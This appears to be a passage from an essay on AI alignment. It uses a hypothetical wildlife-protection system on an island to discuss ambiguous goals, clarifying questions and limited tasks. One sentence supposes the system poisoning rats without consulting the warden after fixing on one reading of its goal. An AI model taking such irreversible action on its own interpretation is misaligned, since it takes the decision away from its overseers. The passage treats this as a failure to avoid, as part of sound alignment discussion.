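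This depends on the system's doubts being accurate. If it had settled on "species" early in its training, a year of oil slicks and loose dogs would have given it no reason to reconsider, and it might poison the rats without asking. When it does ask, its question has to describe how the outcomes differ between the readings, such as how many animals would die and what would happen to the birds otherwise. If it asked only "May I carry out the seabird recovery plan?", a warden who didn't know that the plan involved poison would probably say yes, for the same reason that people in Wentworth's example overlooked the genocide.

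Asking can also help when the warden hasn't decided yet, but then the warden makes the decision in response to the question. The answer may depend on whether the system mentions the dying rats or the eaten chicks first. Other people may object to the answer, as the Fund for Animals did on Anacapa, so the system may also need to determine whose decision it is.

### Limited tasks

People can often avoid the problem by asking for less. "Clear the plastic from the north beach by Friday, then stop" is a good task under all three readings, so the system can do it well without knowing which one the warden has in mind. Someone replying to Steiner similarly argued that natural abstractions would be useful enough if they let people specify a limited technical task, including what it means to leave no strange side effects and to shut down at the end.

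"No side effects" also has to be interpreted at a particular level of description. Dragging a net along the beach might crush a few nests, which would be a disaster for those chicks but make no difference to the species. But a small task limits how much harm a misunderstanding can do, and the warden can inspect the beach before assigning the next task.

The warden could also give the system a narrow task that already reflects a choice of level, such as "remove every rat from the island without killing any native birds". The system would then need to recognize rats and birds, but not to decide what counts as protecting wildlife. The warden would keep control of that decision, which may be the hardest part of the job, but would get no help with it.
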